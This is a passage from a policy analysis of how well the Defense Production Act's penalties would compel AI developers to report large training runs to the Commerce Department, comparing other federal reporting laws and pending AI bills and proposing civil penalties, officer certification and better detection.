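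A company might also fear how the government would use the information it reported. The law firm Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) warned that this information could inform future export controls on AI models, which then faced few such restrictions. A company with many foreign customers could lose far more from those controls than from any fine. But if its competitors reported, withholding its own information would be unlikely to prevent the controls, so the fear of them is a stronger reason for the industry to oppose the rule than for a single company to refuse to report.

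For most developers, then, g was probably closer to $100,000 than to $10 million, at least for the basic quarterly notice. It would have been much higher for companies with bad test results or bad security, whose reports the government would most want to see.

### What else a company could lose

The formula also shows how large L, the other losses from a conviction, would have to be for reporting to be cheaper than not reporting.

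| Gain from silence | p = 10%, fine $10,000 | p = 10%, fine $200,000 | p = 50%, fine $10,000 | p = 50%, fine $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $990,000 | $800,000 | $190,000 | Any loss at all |
| $1 million | $9.99 million | $9.8 million | $1.99 million | $1.8 million |
| $10 million | $99.99 million | $99.8 million | $19.99 million | $19.8 million |

For the larger gains, it hardly matters whether the maximum fine is $10,000 or $200,000. Deterrence depends on the chance of conviction and on L, and there are good reasons to think L could be large.

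Prison is the one serious loss that comes directly from the Act. The executive who ordered the company's silence would face up to a year in jail while the company kept the gain, so the executive would have to weigh the risk personally. An executive who would pay $10 million to avoid a conviction, and who put the risk at 1%, ought to want $100,000 personally before agreeing to ignore BIS. Few general counsels stand to gain anywhere near that much from one missing report. The company could not easily compensate them for the risk either. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Delaware law lets a company cover an officer's costs in a criminal case only if the officer had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. Someone convicted of a willful offense would struggle to show that.

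A company selling shares must also tell investors about its important legal risks, and they can sue if it leaves one out. Anthropic's filing contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, and lists 22 underwriters, the banks that sell the shares and can be liable for errors in the prospectus. The underwriters' lawyers would ask whether the company was complying with federal law. A $200,000 fine would be too small to matter to shareholders of a company with annualized revenue of about $68 billion, but a criminal charge might matter a great deal, especially if it suggested that managers were hiding a dangerous model.

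The government is also a customer and a regulator. Anthropic warned investors that government actions and attitudes toward it could cause lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The risks it listed include the Pentagon, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). If refusing to report carried a 10% chance of costing the company a thousandth of its annualized revenue, the expected loss would be $6.8 million, 340 times the expected loss from a $200,000 fine at the same odds.

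Some of these losses would also come well before a conviction, so the basic formula understates deterrence. An agency can stop buying from a company as soon as it learns of the refusal. The earlier odds gave BIS a 90% chance of noticing but only a 12.6% chance of securing a conviction. At those odds, deterring a company that stood to gain $1 million would take about $7.7 million in other losses if they came only with conviction, but about $1.1 million if they came as soon as BIS noticed. BIS could also insist on the report, with a court order if necessary, so a company that was caught might lose part of its gain from staying silent.

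The loss from refusing to report, L, could easily be large enough to make a company report, but it depends heavily on politics. A government that cared about reporting could cause serious problems for a company that refused, while one that didn't care would impose no loss. A company might even gain customers or staff by refusing an unpopular demand.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a fast-growing company can withstand a lot of anger from government officials. The figures Rijo reported imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and show $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third. The company might have grown even faster without the dispute, but the dispute clearly did not do severe damage to its business.

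### Evidence on small fines and reporting duties

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a well-known study of small penalties, found that parents collected their children late more often after daycare centers began fining them for it. The experiment covered ten private centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six of the centers, chosen at random, began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The fine was less than 1% of the monthly fee, and a parking ticket cost 75 shekels. The centers dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17.

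| Average late pickups per center each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled where parents were fined, and did not fall when the fine ended. One explanation Gneezy and Rustichini offered is that before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the center might even have expelled their child. Once the center set a fine of 10 shekels, parents concluded that nothing worse would follow.

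The study was small, and it counted only the total number of late pickups at each center, as Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) noted in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*. It therefore can't show whether more parents came late or the same parents came late more often. Gneezy and Rustichini did not claim that every fine increases lateness, and they thought a very large one would probably stop it altogether.

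The information explanation could apply to BIS surveys. A manager who vaguely fears "federal penalties" may worry less after reading on the form that the maximum fine is $10,000. But an AI developer's lawyers would look up the maximum anyway, so they would learn nothing reassuring from the form. Unlike a late fee, a section 705 fine also comes with a criminal conviction, and the government could still go to court for the report after the company paid. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against a small criminal fine than against a small automatic one.

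Studies of actual reporting laws are more relevant. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to submit results to a public government database under US law. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had never imposed one. Sponsors submitted results on time for 41% of the trials and had submitted them for 64% by the time of the study. Industry sponsors did much better than universities and other noncommercial sponsors, perhaps because drug companies need regulators' goodwill and have compliance departments. The threat of a large fine did not secure prompt reporting when the government never imposed one, though sponsors eventually submitted results for most trials.

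Companies also miss reporting duties because they don't know about them. Brehm and Hamilton studied Minnesota factories that failed to file federal reports on toxic chemicals, and concluded in 1996 that ignorance explained the failures better than deliberate evasion. A bigger fine does little to fix ignorance, and a company that doesn't know about its duty to report commits no crime under section 705. But the few large developers that the AI rule would have covered would seldom have failed to report for this reason.

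There is less evidence about AI companies themselves. They have sometimes been late with disclosures that no law required. In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish a report with each significant new model, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later, after critics had noticed it was missing.

Anthropic's share offering shows how a developer behaves when it must disclose information to get something it wants. The first version of its filing left out third-quarter results and the total of its purchase commitments. According to Rijo, it supplied both a week later, reporting about $895.4 billion in commitments, almost all for computing. It also warned that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI progress, which is close to what BIS wanted to learn from developers.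 The company cannot sell the shares until its registration takes effect, so withholding information would have cost it far more than any fine. BIS could not apply the same pressure, because developers needed nothing from it to train a model.

### Detection

A company's chance of getting caught depends on whether it ignores the survey or answers it incompletely. BIS knows which developers received its surveys, so it would notice if OpenAI or Google failed to reply. It would have much more trouble noticing that a company had reported three large training runs and left out a fourth.

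Outsiders can use public estimates of a company's chips to tell that it is large enough to have a reporting duty, but not to find an individual training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimated that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. A company could exceed the reporting threshold in about 100 days with 30,000 such chips, which is a fiftieth of the difference between the low and high estimates.

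Developers also train some models that they never release, as Denain and Wu explain, and a large run of this kind might leave no public trace. The problem is likely to grow. Epoch AI projects that a fixed computing threshold would eventually cover a large number of models, and it notes that models further behind the leaders are less likely to be publicly documented.

If BIS had only a 10% chance of noticing a hidden run, and the odds of a charge and a conviction stayed the same, the overall chance of conviction (p) would fall from 12.6% to 1.4%. The government could respond by raising the fine or improving detection. Suppose the company's other losses from a conviction would be $5 million.

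| Policy | Chance of conviction | Fine | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.4% | $200,000 | $72,800 |
| Fine nine times higher | 1.4% | $1.8 million | $95,200 |
| Detection nine times likelier | 12.6% | $200,000 | $655,200 |

Better detection would deter a company far more than a higher fine because it makes every loss more likely, while a higher fine increases only the smallest loss. Raising the fine would deter more if the fine were already much larger than the other losses. Whistleblowers, inspections of data centers and records from cloud providers could all improve detection. Section 705 already allows inspections, but a small survey staff is not set up to carry them out.

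### Which companies the penalty would bind

The penalty would probably be enough to deter a company that sees reporting as a minor nuisance. Such a company gains perhaps $50,000 a year by not reporting, and its lawyers would advise it to comply with any valid federal law regardless of the fine. Most large developers would probably see reporting the basic facts about their training runs and clusters this way. A developer that is about to sell shares or depends on federal contracts would have even more reason to report.

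The penalty would be much less likely to deter a company that had bad news to report. If a test had shown that an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon, reporting it might bring political pressure, a delayed release or a lawsuit, and staying silent could be worth many millions of dollars. The company could also send the quarterly notice but answer the difficult questions vaguely. Prosecutors would find it harder to prove that a vague answer was a willful violation than to prove that a company had sent nothing.

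A $200,000 penalty would also not deter a company that objects to the reporting duty on principle or thinks it unlawful, because the company would expect to spend more than that on the court case.

The fine itself would hurt only a fairly small company. For a firm with $47 million in annual revenue, the upper limit BIS used for a small business in this industry, $200,000 is about a day and a half of revenue. The same share of Anthropic's annualized revenue would be about $289 million. But the smaller firm could not have paid for a run of 10^26 operations out of its revenue. It might pay for one with investors' money, or in a few years if computing becomes cheap enough and BIS leaves the threshold unchanged.

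The proposed rule also left a gap for foreign developers. It covered Americans, permanent residents, organizations formed under US law and individuals located in the United States. A foreign company training a model abroad would have had no duty to report it, so even a larger penalty could not have made the company report.

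## Penalties in other federal reporting laws and in recent bills

Many other federal reporting laws let the government seek a fine without a criminal case. These civil fines are sometimes smaller than the $200,000 a company risks under section 705, but they are much easier to impose because the government usually doesn't have to prove willfulness. Congress has considered raising the fine stated in section 705, but that would not change the effective maximum. Separate AI bills have proposed much larger penalties.

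### Foreign-investment surveys

The closest comparison is another set of compulsory Commerce Department surveys. The department's Bureau of Economic Analysis collects data on US companies' businesses abroad and on foreign-owned businesses in the United States. The enforcement section of the 1976 law behind these surveys, 22 U.S.C. 3105 in the U.S. Code, gives the government three remedies:

- a civil penalty of $2,500 to $25,000 for failing to supply required information;
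- a court order to supply it;
- a criminal fine of up to $10,000, and up to a year in prison for an individual, for a willful failure.

The criminal penalty matches the one stated in section 705, and the general sentencing law raises the fine in the same way. The civil penalty applies whatever the company's state of mind, and the DPA has no comparable penalty. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised the civil penalty to between $5,911 and $59,114.

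A judge can order the report and impose the civil penalty in the same lawsuit. A company that waited until the judge's deadline to report could therefore still owe a fine for being late. Under the DPA, it would owe nothing unless it was prosecuted.

If BIS had this power, four missed AI reports could cost a company up to about $236,000 in civil penalties, compared with $800,000 for four criminal convictions. The civil penalties might still be the more serious threat. With the 12.6% chance of conviction assumed earlier, the expected criminal fine for one missed report is $25,200. A civil penalty of $59,114 would have the same expected cost if the company had about a 43% chance of paying it. A chance that high is plausible when the government only has to show that a report was due and never arrived.

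The law also addresses individual responsibility more fully than section 705 does. Its criminal clause expressly covers any officer, director, employee or agent who knowingly takes part in a corporation's violation. When a company reports under oath, the officer directly responsible for compiling the information must swear that it is complete and, to the best of that officer's knowledge, substantially accurate. At an AI developer, the person swearing the oath would probably know how large the training runs were, so the company would find it harder to blame a reporting failure on poor communication between its engineers and lawyers.

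Congress raised the maximum civil penalty from $10,000 in 1990 and added a minimum. But there is no well-known case of the government collecting the penalty, so the law is poor evidence that a civil penalty improves compliance.

### Merger filings

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (15 U.S.C. 18a) has been enforced much more actively. It requires the parties to a large acquisition to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the deal. The basic threshold in 2026 is a transaction value of $133.9 million.

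Anyone who violates the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act can owe up to $53,088 for each day of the violation, at the 2025 rate. The government sues in federal court and doesn't have to prove intent. A judge decides the amount, although most defendants settle. The fine applies to officers, directors and partners as well as companies.

Congress originally set the merger penalty at $10,000 a day. It has since risen more than fivefold because federal agencies must regularly adjust civil penalties for inflation. That requirement does not cover criminal fines, so the $10,000 criminal fine in section 705 has not changed since 1992.

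In 2024, GameStop chief executive Ryan Cohen agreed to pay $985,320 for failing to file before buying shares in Wells Fargo. The payment equaled about 19 days of violation at that year's maximum daily rate, but the violation lasted far longer. The agencies usually forgive a first accidental failure if the company files promptly after discovering it. The maximum is therefore a poor guide to what violators pay, but it gives the government a strong position in settlement talks.

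The same penalty can apply to an incomplete report. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR, alleging that it had altered documents in some merger filings and omitted required documents from others. KKR denied wrongdoing. Under the DPA, BIS would have had only criminal law to use against an AI developer that sent a vague or partial answer.

A similar daily fine for AI reporting would reach $5.3 million after 100 days. That would be small for the largest developers, since Anthropic takes in about that much revenue every 41 minutes at its third-quarter 2026 rate. But unlike a $200,000 fine, it could deter a company that stood to gain $1 million by not reporting, if the chance of paying the full amount was above about 19%.

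Merging companies have another reason to file, because they can't lawfully complete the deal until they have notified the government and the waiting period has ended. A court can extend that period if a filing is inadequate. Under BIS's proposed rule, an AI developer that failed to report could still have continued training its model and released it.

### Foreign accounts and company owners

Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign financial accounts must report them to the Treasury Department each year. In 2025, the maximum penalty was $16,536 for an accidental failure and the greater of $165,353 or half the account balance for a willful one. The Internal Revenue Service can assess these penalties without going to court, although it may have to sue to collect them.

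The way a law counts violations can greatly change the total penalty. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), Alexandru Bittner had filed five annual reports late, and the government calculated a penalty of $2.72 million by counting 272 account entries as separate violations. The Supreme Court held that the penalty for an accidental violation applies once per report, which reduced the total to $50,000.

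An AI company that left three training runs out of one quarterly notice would make the same argument. It would say that section 705 required only one act, sending a complete notice. A law that set a penalty for each unreported run would avoid that dispute and make hiding several runs more expensive.

Penalties also depend on the administration in power. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required millions of companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. In 2025, a willful failure to report could lead to a civil penalty of up to $606 a day, a criminal fine, and up to two years in prison. In March of that year, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which meant nearly all the companies the Act had covered. A president who disliked an AI reporting law might try to do the same if the law let an agency grant exemptions.

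### Cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 imposes no fine for failing to report. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, health care and communications to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

If the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency thinks a company has failed to report, it can ask the company for the information. After 72 hours without an adequate response, it can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a judge to enforce it, and the judge can punish disobedience as contempt.

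This process closely resembles the one BIS can use after a company ignores a survey. Section 705 is stronger in one respect, since it also makes willful refusal a crime. So as recently as 2022, Congress created weaker penalties for withholding information that the government may need within hours. During a 100-day training run, the faster subpoena would have saved BIS only days, because the Justice Department and the courts would have caused most of the delay.

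The 2022 law gives companies a different reason to cooperate. The government generally cannot regulate a company using information obtained solely from its report, and nobody can sue the company for submitting the report. But if the company waits for a subpoena, the agency can pass the company's answers to regulators or prosecutors. Section 705 provides confidentiality but no such protection against regulation, and regulation might be what some AI developers fear most.

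The reporting duty begins only when the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it. There is no well-known enforcement case.

### The laws compared

The table uses 2025 figures for civil penalties and the effective maximum for section 705.

| Law | What triggers liability | Must it be willful? | Amount | Who imposes it | Example |
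|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, section 705 | Failing to answer a survey or follow a reporting rule | Yes | Up to $200,000 per offense for a company | A judge, after a conviction | No well-known prosecution |
| Foreign-investment surveys | Failing to supply required information | No, for the civil penalty | $5,911 to $59,114 | A judge | No well-known penalty |
| Merger filings | Failing to file properly, or completing a deal too early | No | Up to $53,088 a day | A judge | Cohen paid $985,320 |
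| Foreign accounts | Failing to file an accurate report on time | No, but willfulness raises the limit | Up to $16,536 per report if accidental | The Treasury | Bittner owed $50,000 |
| Cyber incidents | Disobeying a court order to answer a subpoena | No | No fixed sum | A judge, through contempt | No well-known case |

The DPA is the only law in the table whose fixed fines all require a criminal conviction.

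### A second version of section 705

The President also has a power to collect industrial information that would not lapse with the DPA. *Data collection authority of President*, 10 U.S.C. 4818, repeats much of section 705 almost word for word. It allows the President to require reports and inspect premises, and it punishes willful refusal with up to a year in prison. Congress added it in 1992 and raised section 705's fine to $10,000 the same year.

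Section 4818 provides that an offender "shall be fined under title 18", which contains the general sentencing law, and names no sum itself. The maximum for a company is therefore clearly $200,000, or more if prosecutors can prove a large enough gain or loss.

A company charged under section 705 could cite this contrast to argue that Congress knew how to apply the general fines and chose $10,000 instead. That argument is still weak because section 705 contains no exemption, but Congress could end the dispute by copying the wording of section 4818.

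If the DPA expired, a president might turn to section 4818 for AI reporting, since that section has no expiry date, but it would be harder to apply. It can be used only to carry out certain chapters of military law, mainly on defense technology and industry, and its definition of national defense omits homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Like section 705, it also requires the government to define an inquiry's purpose and check for existing data first.

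Enforcement would also be less certain under section 4818, which mentions subpoenas but does not specify how a court would enforce them. Section 706 lets the government seek an injunction, but section 4818 has no equivalent provision. The government would need another legal basis for asking a judge to order a report.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), a House bill, would raise the stated fine for failing to report from $10,000 to $100,000. It would make the same change for officials who leak confidential answers and for people who violate Title I. The maximum prison term would stay at one year, and failing to report would still carry no civil penalty.

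The new figure would be about seven times the original 1950 fine, adjusted for inflation. It would not change the effective maximum, because the general sentencing law already allows a fine at least that large.

| Maximum fine for one failure to report | Now | Under H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the DPA | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Effective maximum, individual | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Effective maximum, company | $200,000 | $200,000 |
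| Company, if a court treats the stated figure as the limit | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The increase would matter most if a court accepted the argument that the stated figure is the real limit, because a company's maximum fine would then rise tenfold. But the bill might strengthen that argument, because a company would ask why Congress wrote $100,000 into the Act if courts could already impose $200,000. Prosecutors would have the same reply as they do about the 1992 increase.

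A larger number in the statute might also make companies take BIS's survey forms more seriously, and judges might read the change as a sign that Congress considered the offense more serious. However, BIS could warn companies about a possible $200,000 fine, instead of quoting $10,000, without a new law. The Census Bureau already tells households that the general sentencing law raises the maximum fine for refusing its American Community Survey from $100 to $5,000.

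The bill's other changes would affect AI reporting more, and most would help a company resist it. The bill would cut the words "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 705, so BIS could collect only information "necessary" to administer the Act. It would also limit information collection for industry studies to what is "essential" for them.

Under the narrower wording, BIS could probably still ask how many large training runs a company had planned, but its open-ended questions and those about test results would be even harder to defend.

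The bill would also bar the government from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, which it defines to include information whose disclosure could cause an individual substantial "embarrassment" or "inconvenience". A developer might cite this provision to withhold the names of employees with access to its model weights. BIS could avoid most of the problem by asking instead for job titles and the number of people with access.

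The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill would create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies affect activities essential to national defense. The subcommittee would have to consider AI when deciding which technologies to cover. If the Act called for such a study, BIS might find it easier to argue that it needed information about AI to administer the Act.

### Challenges in the D.C. Circuit

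H.R. 7688 would require anyone challenging a government action under the Act to file the civil action in the D.C. Circuit. A company contesting an AI reporting rule could no longer seek a sympathetic trial judge elsewhere. The case would also start in an appeals court, which would remove one stage of litigation and could settle the rule's validity sooner.

Mehra's test for whether the reports are connected to defense needs comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a D.C. Circuit decision. The same court upheld the fine against Twitter in *In re Sealed Case*. Neither decision shows how the court would view an AI reporting rule, but a company's lawyers would have to address both if a challenge led to a contempt dispute.

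The restriction covers civil actions that challenge government action, so as worded it would not stop a company from arguing in a criminal trial that BIS had no power to demand the report. The government could also ask a trial court outside Washington to enforce the rule. In either case, a judge outside Washington could face questions about the rule's validity, though the government would probably argue that the company should have raised them in the D.C. Circuit first.

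The bill would also make new DPA regulations subject to the general law on public comment, 5 U.S.C. 553. This would have made little difference to the 2024 AI proposal, because BIS published it for comment anyway. But the change could slow a future administration that wanted to introduce a reporting rule without notice.

### Where the bill stands

Representative Warren Davidson introduced H.R. 7688 on February 25, 2026, with cosponsors from both parties. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for it on April 15, and it then went onto the calendar of bills awaiting action by the full House. A draft dated June 16 from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) opens with the same provisions and was apparently meant as an amendment to the annual defense bill. H.R. 7688 still had no Senate companion in mid-August.

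The stopgap law that extended the DPA did not adopt the bill's penalties. The Senate passed the stopgap 90–6 on August 8, and it became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The text in the Congressional Record changes only the DPA's expiry date, so the stated fine is still $10,000 as of early December.

Congress usually extends the Act, and the Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950. But the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, much longer than it did in late 2025. If another stopgap changes only the Act's expiration date, the penalties in H.R. 7688 will still need separate legislation.

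### Federal AI bills

AI-specific bills have proposed penalties large enough to matter to a large developer. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a Department of Energy testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, provide information that could include code, training data and model weights.

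A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day and could not lawfully deploy the model. The fine for each day would be at least five times the effective maximum for one offense under section 705. The ban on deployment might be the stronger threat for a company the size of Anthropic, since $1 million is about half a percent of its average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

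Under the high minimum, a developer that sent one requested file a day late could owe the same daily amount as one that refused to cooperate at all. Officials might hesitate to enforce the law against small violations, and a company would probably challenge a very large fine for a minor delay as unconstitutionally excessive.

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 (S. 5616), which Senator Mitt Romney introduced with colleagues from both parties, would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department. The office would have reviewed the most advanced models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks before developers deployed them. Violations would have carried civil and criminal penalties.

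A 2023 Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), had more modest penalties. It would have required reports to the Commerce Department about certain high-impact uses of AI. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. A missing report may not involve a transaction, so $300,000 might often have been the limit. That is close to section 705's effective maximum, but the government could have imposed it without a criminal conviction.

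Under the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 (H.R. 6881), the FTC would have treated a failure to disclose required information about a model as a violation of its consumer protection rules. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate, and can count each day of a continuing failure separately. It must show that the company knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that a rule prohibited its conduct, which is easier to prove than willfulness.

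California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI models also use civil penalties, so this approach is no longer confined to proposals.

The Romney, Thune and transparency bills expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. H.R. 7688 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will also expire unless Congress passes them by January 3, 2027, although their sponsors could reintroduce them.

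## What a dedicated reporting statute would need to add

Congress could fix most of section 705's weaknesses in one new law. The closest model is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

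The bill would not bring back the notice that BIS wanted, because companies would not have to announce large training runs in advance. Larger developers would have to register, but the registration form covers owners, offices and contacts rather than training runs. The other duties concern safety plans, audits, released models, incidents and the risks of models in internal use. To require advance notice, Congress would need to add it to the bill or write a separate law.

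### An explicit and lasting duty

The statute itself should specify who must report, what they must report, and when. Executive Order 14110 left that to the Commerce Department, which never finished its rule, and the 2022 cyber incident law also depends on an agency rule. A basic reporting duty with a start date in the statute would bind companies even if the agency missed its deadlines.

An explicit duty would also remove a company's best legal defense. Mehra argues that Congress never gave the President power under the DPA to demand these reports. That argument would not apply if Congress required the reports itself, and a company could then challenge the duty only under the Constitution. A clear statute would help companies too. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* warns that without one, both governments and developers may be unsure how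 advanced AI should be managed.

The drafter would then have to decide who can change the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise it but not lower it. A 2025 Senate bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Both approaches prevent an agency from extending the requirement to small companies on its own. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, a threshold that can only rise will miss them. Congress could instead let the agency lower the threshold, but not below a fixed floor such as 10^25 operations.

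The FRONTIER Act improves on a simple threshold by counting later fine-tuning toward the original training run's total, so a company could not avoid the law by stopping just below 10^26 operations and continuing under another name.

The reporting duty should also last longer than the DPA's short extensions. A dedicated law would not guarantee this. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, whose transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider rules that may have become outdated. A ten-year term with a review every two years would do much the same without the DPA's repeated lapses. The law should state that reports already due remain due after it expires.

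No statute can make a president enforce it, but Congress could at least deny the agency the power to exempt whole classes of companies. The Treasury used that power in 2025 to exempt most companies from the law on reporting company ownership. The FRONTIER Act goes further by letting state attorneys general sue if they have opted in to receive reports. That would make it harder for one administration to make the law ineffective, but a developer might face demands from officials in many states.

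### Civil penalties for missed reports, criminal penalties for concealment

Because the DPA lets a company delay until a judge orders it to report, a new law needs a civil penalty that starts on the day the report is due and remains payable after the company files. The government should have to prove only that a report was due and did not arrive.

The FRONTIER Act would impose a penalty of up to $1 million for violating its transparency and reporting section, and each day would count as a separate violation. A large developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day. Neither penalty requires proof of willfulness. In the same lawsuit, the Attorney General could also seek an injunction to make the company comply with the reporting section.

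A penalty that does not require willfulness can punish companies for honest mistakes about the size of a run near the threshold. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the agency to publish one method for calculating a run's size. It could also require companies to report once their estimate reaches 90% of the threshold, and waive the penalty for a company that corrects a first mistake within 30 days of finding it.

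Criminal penalties would still be useful against people who deliberately hide a run, for example by splitting it among subsidiaries or falsifying the chip logs. Making it a felony to knowingly conceal a reportable run would also remove the legal advantage that companies now have if they stay silent rather than file a false report. Prosecutors would rarely need the felony charge, because the civil penalty would cover ordinary failures to report.

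The FRONTIER Act would reserve its criminal penalty for willfully violating an order from the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The civil penalty for violating such an order would be up to $10 million a day.

### A penalty based on training cost

A fixed penalty deters less as training becomes more expensive. Inflation adjustments help very little. At 3% inflation, a $25 million penalty would rise to only about $29 million in five years, while training costs have been rising far faster.

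Suppose a company gains 0.2% of a model's training cost by keeping the run secret. Suppose also that once the agency notices a missing report, it has an 80% chance of collecting the penalty. Ignoring the company's other losses, the penalty deters it if

detection rate > gain ÷ (0.8 × penalty)

The table compares a single fixed penalty of $1 million with a penalty of 5% of the training cost, as the company's models grow.

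| Training cost | Gain from silence | Detection rate needed, $1 million penalty | Detection rate needed, 5% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $400,000 | 50% | 5% |
| $500 million | $1 million | Cannot deter | 5% |
| $2 billion | $4 million | Cannot deter | 5% |

The needed detection rate stays at 5% in the last column because the penalty grows as fast as the gain. For comparison, under the earlier assumptions about charges and convictions, the expected cost of the $200,000 criminal fine would be only $28,000 even if BIS noticed every missing report.

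The percentage works less well when the gain is unrelated to the training cost. If the company had spent $500 million training a model and would lose $50 million by revealing a bad test result, the 5% penalty of $25 million could not deter it. At a 10% detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed $625 million, which is more than the training cost. At a 50% detection rate, $125 million would be enough.

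A 5% penalty would also be far too harsh for an email sent one day late. Congress could instead charge 0.05% of the training cost for each day of delay, up to 100 days. The company with the $500 million model would owe $250,000 a day. If it reported on day 72, the court's deadline in the earlier timeline, it would owe $18 million.

The FRONTIER Act's fixed daily penalty could reach $72 million over the same period. That is 36% of the cost of a $200 million model but 3.6% of the cost of a $2 billion one. A fixed daily penalty can therefore deter almost any developer, though it is much harsher on smaller ones.

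The main practical difficulty is measuring the training cost, because a company that hides a run also controls its accounts. It could argue that it already owned the chips or that most of the spending was research. The FRONTIER Act's definition of development spending, which the act uses to decide which companies are large, would limit such arguments because it counts amounts paid for training, fine-tuning, security and testing, however the company accounts for them. Congress could avoid most of the dispute by basing the penalty on the number of operations and a price per operation that the agency publishes each year. If 10^26 operations cost $300 million, a 5% penalty would be $15 million.

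### A named officer

To close the gap between what a company's engineers and its lawyers know, the statute could require a senior officer with authority over computing to certify each report after a reasonable inquiry.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies to certify their companies' financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years.

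The certificate would be most useful if companies had to file it even when they had nothing to report. The statute could require every owner or major renter of a large computing cluster to certify once a year that it had reported all its training runs above the threshold or that it had none. A company hiding a run would then have to file a false certificate with the government in an officer's name or miss a deadline the agency was monitoring.

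The FRONTIER Act requires the outside auditor to sign the compliance audit, but its registration provision requires the developer to provide only three points of contact. Adding an officer's certificate would add little burden, though officers would probably demand written assurances from their staff, which would create paperwork, and some would disclose too much to protect themselves.

### Finding missing reports

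The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, concentrated on detection when it commented on the BIS proposal. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, made five recommendations for the institute, and none of them was a higher fine. Three concerned independent ways to check what companies reported:

- a confidential channel through which workers could contact BIS without telling their employer;
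- a registry of large collections of advanced chips, with reports from chip makers on large sales and from data centers on the chips they hold;
- standards for verifying the registry directly, including features in the chips that show where they are and how customers use them.

The registry would show who had enough chips for a reportable run, and cloud companies could notice the sudden, sustained use that large-scale training produces. Unlike either of these, a worker could prove that a company had used its chips for a single run above the threshold. The worker could also tell the agency that a test result in the report was misleading.

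Workers need protection if they are to come forward. California's law on advanced AI bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks and requires companies to provide anonymous internal reporting channels, according to JD Supra. The Great American AI Act draft also included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public confidentially report a safety incident, but its sponsors' summary lists no protection against retaliation.

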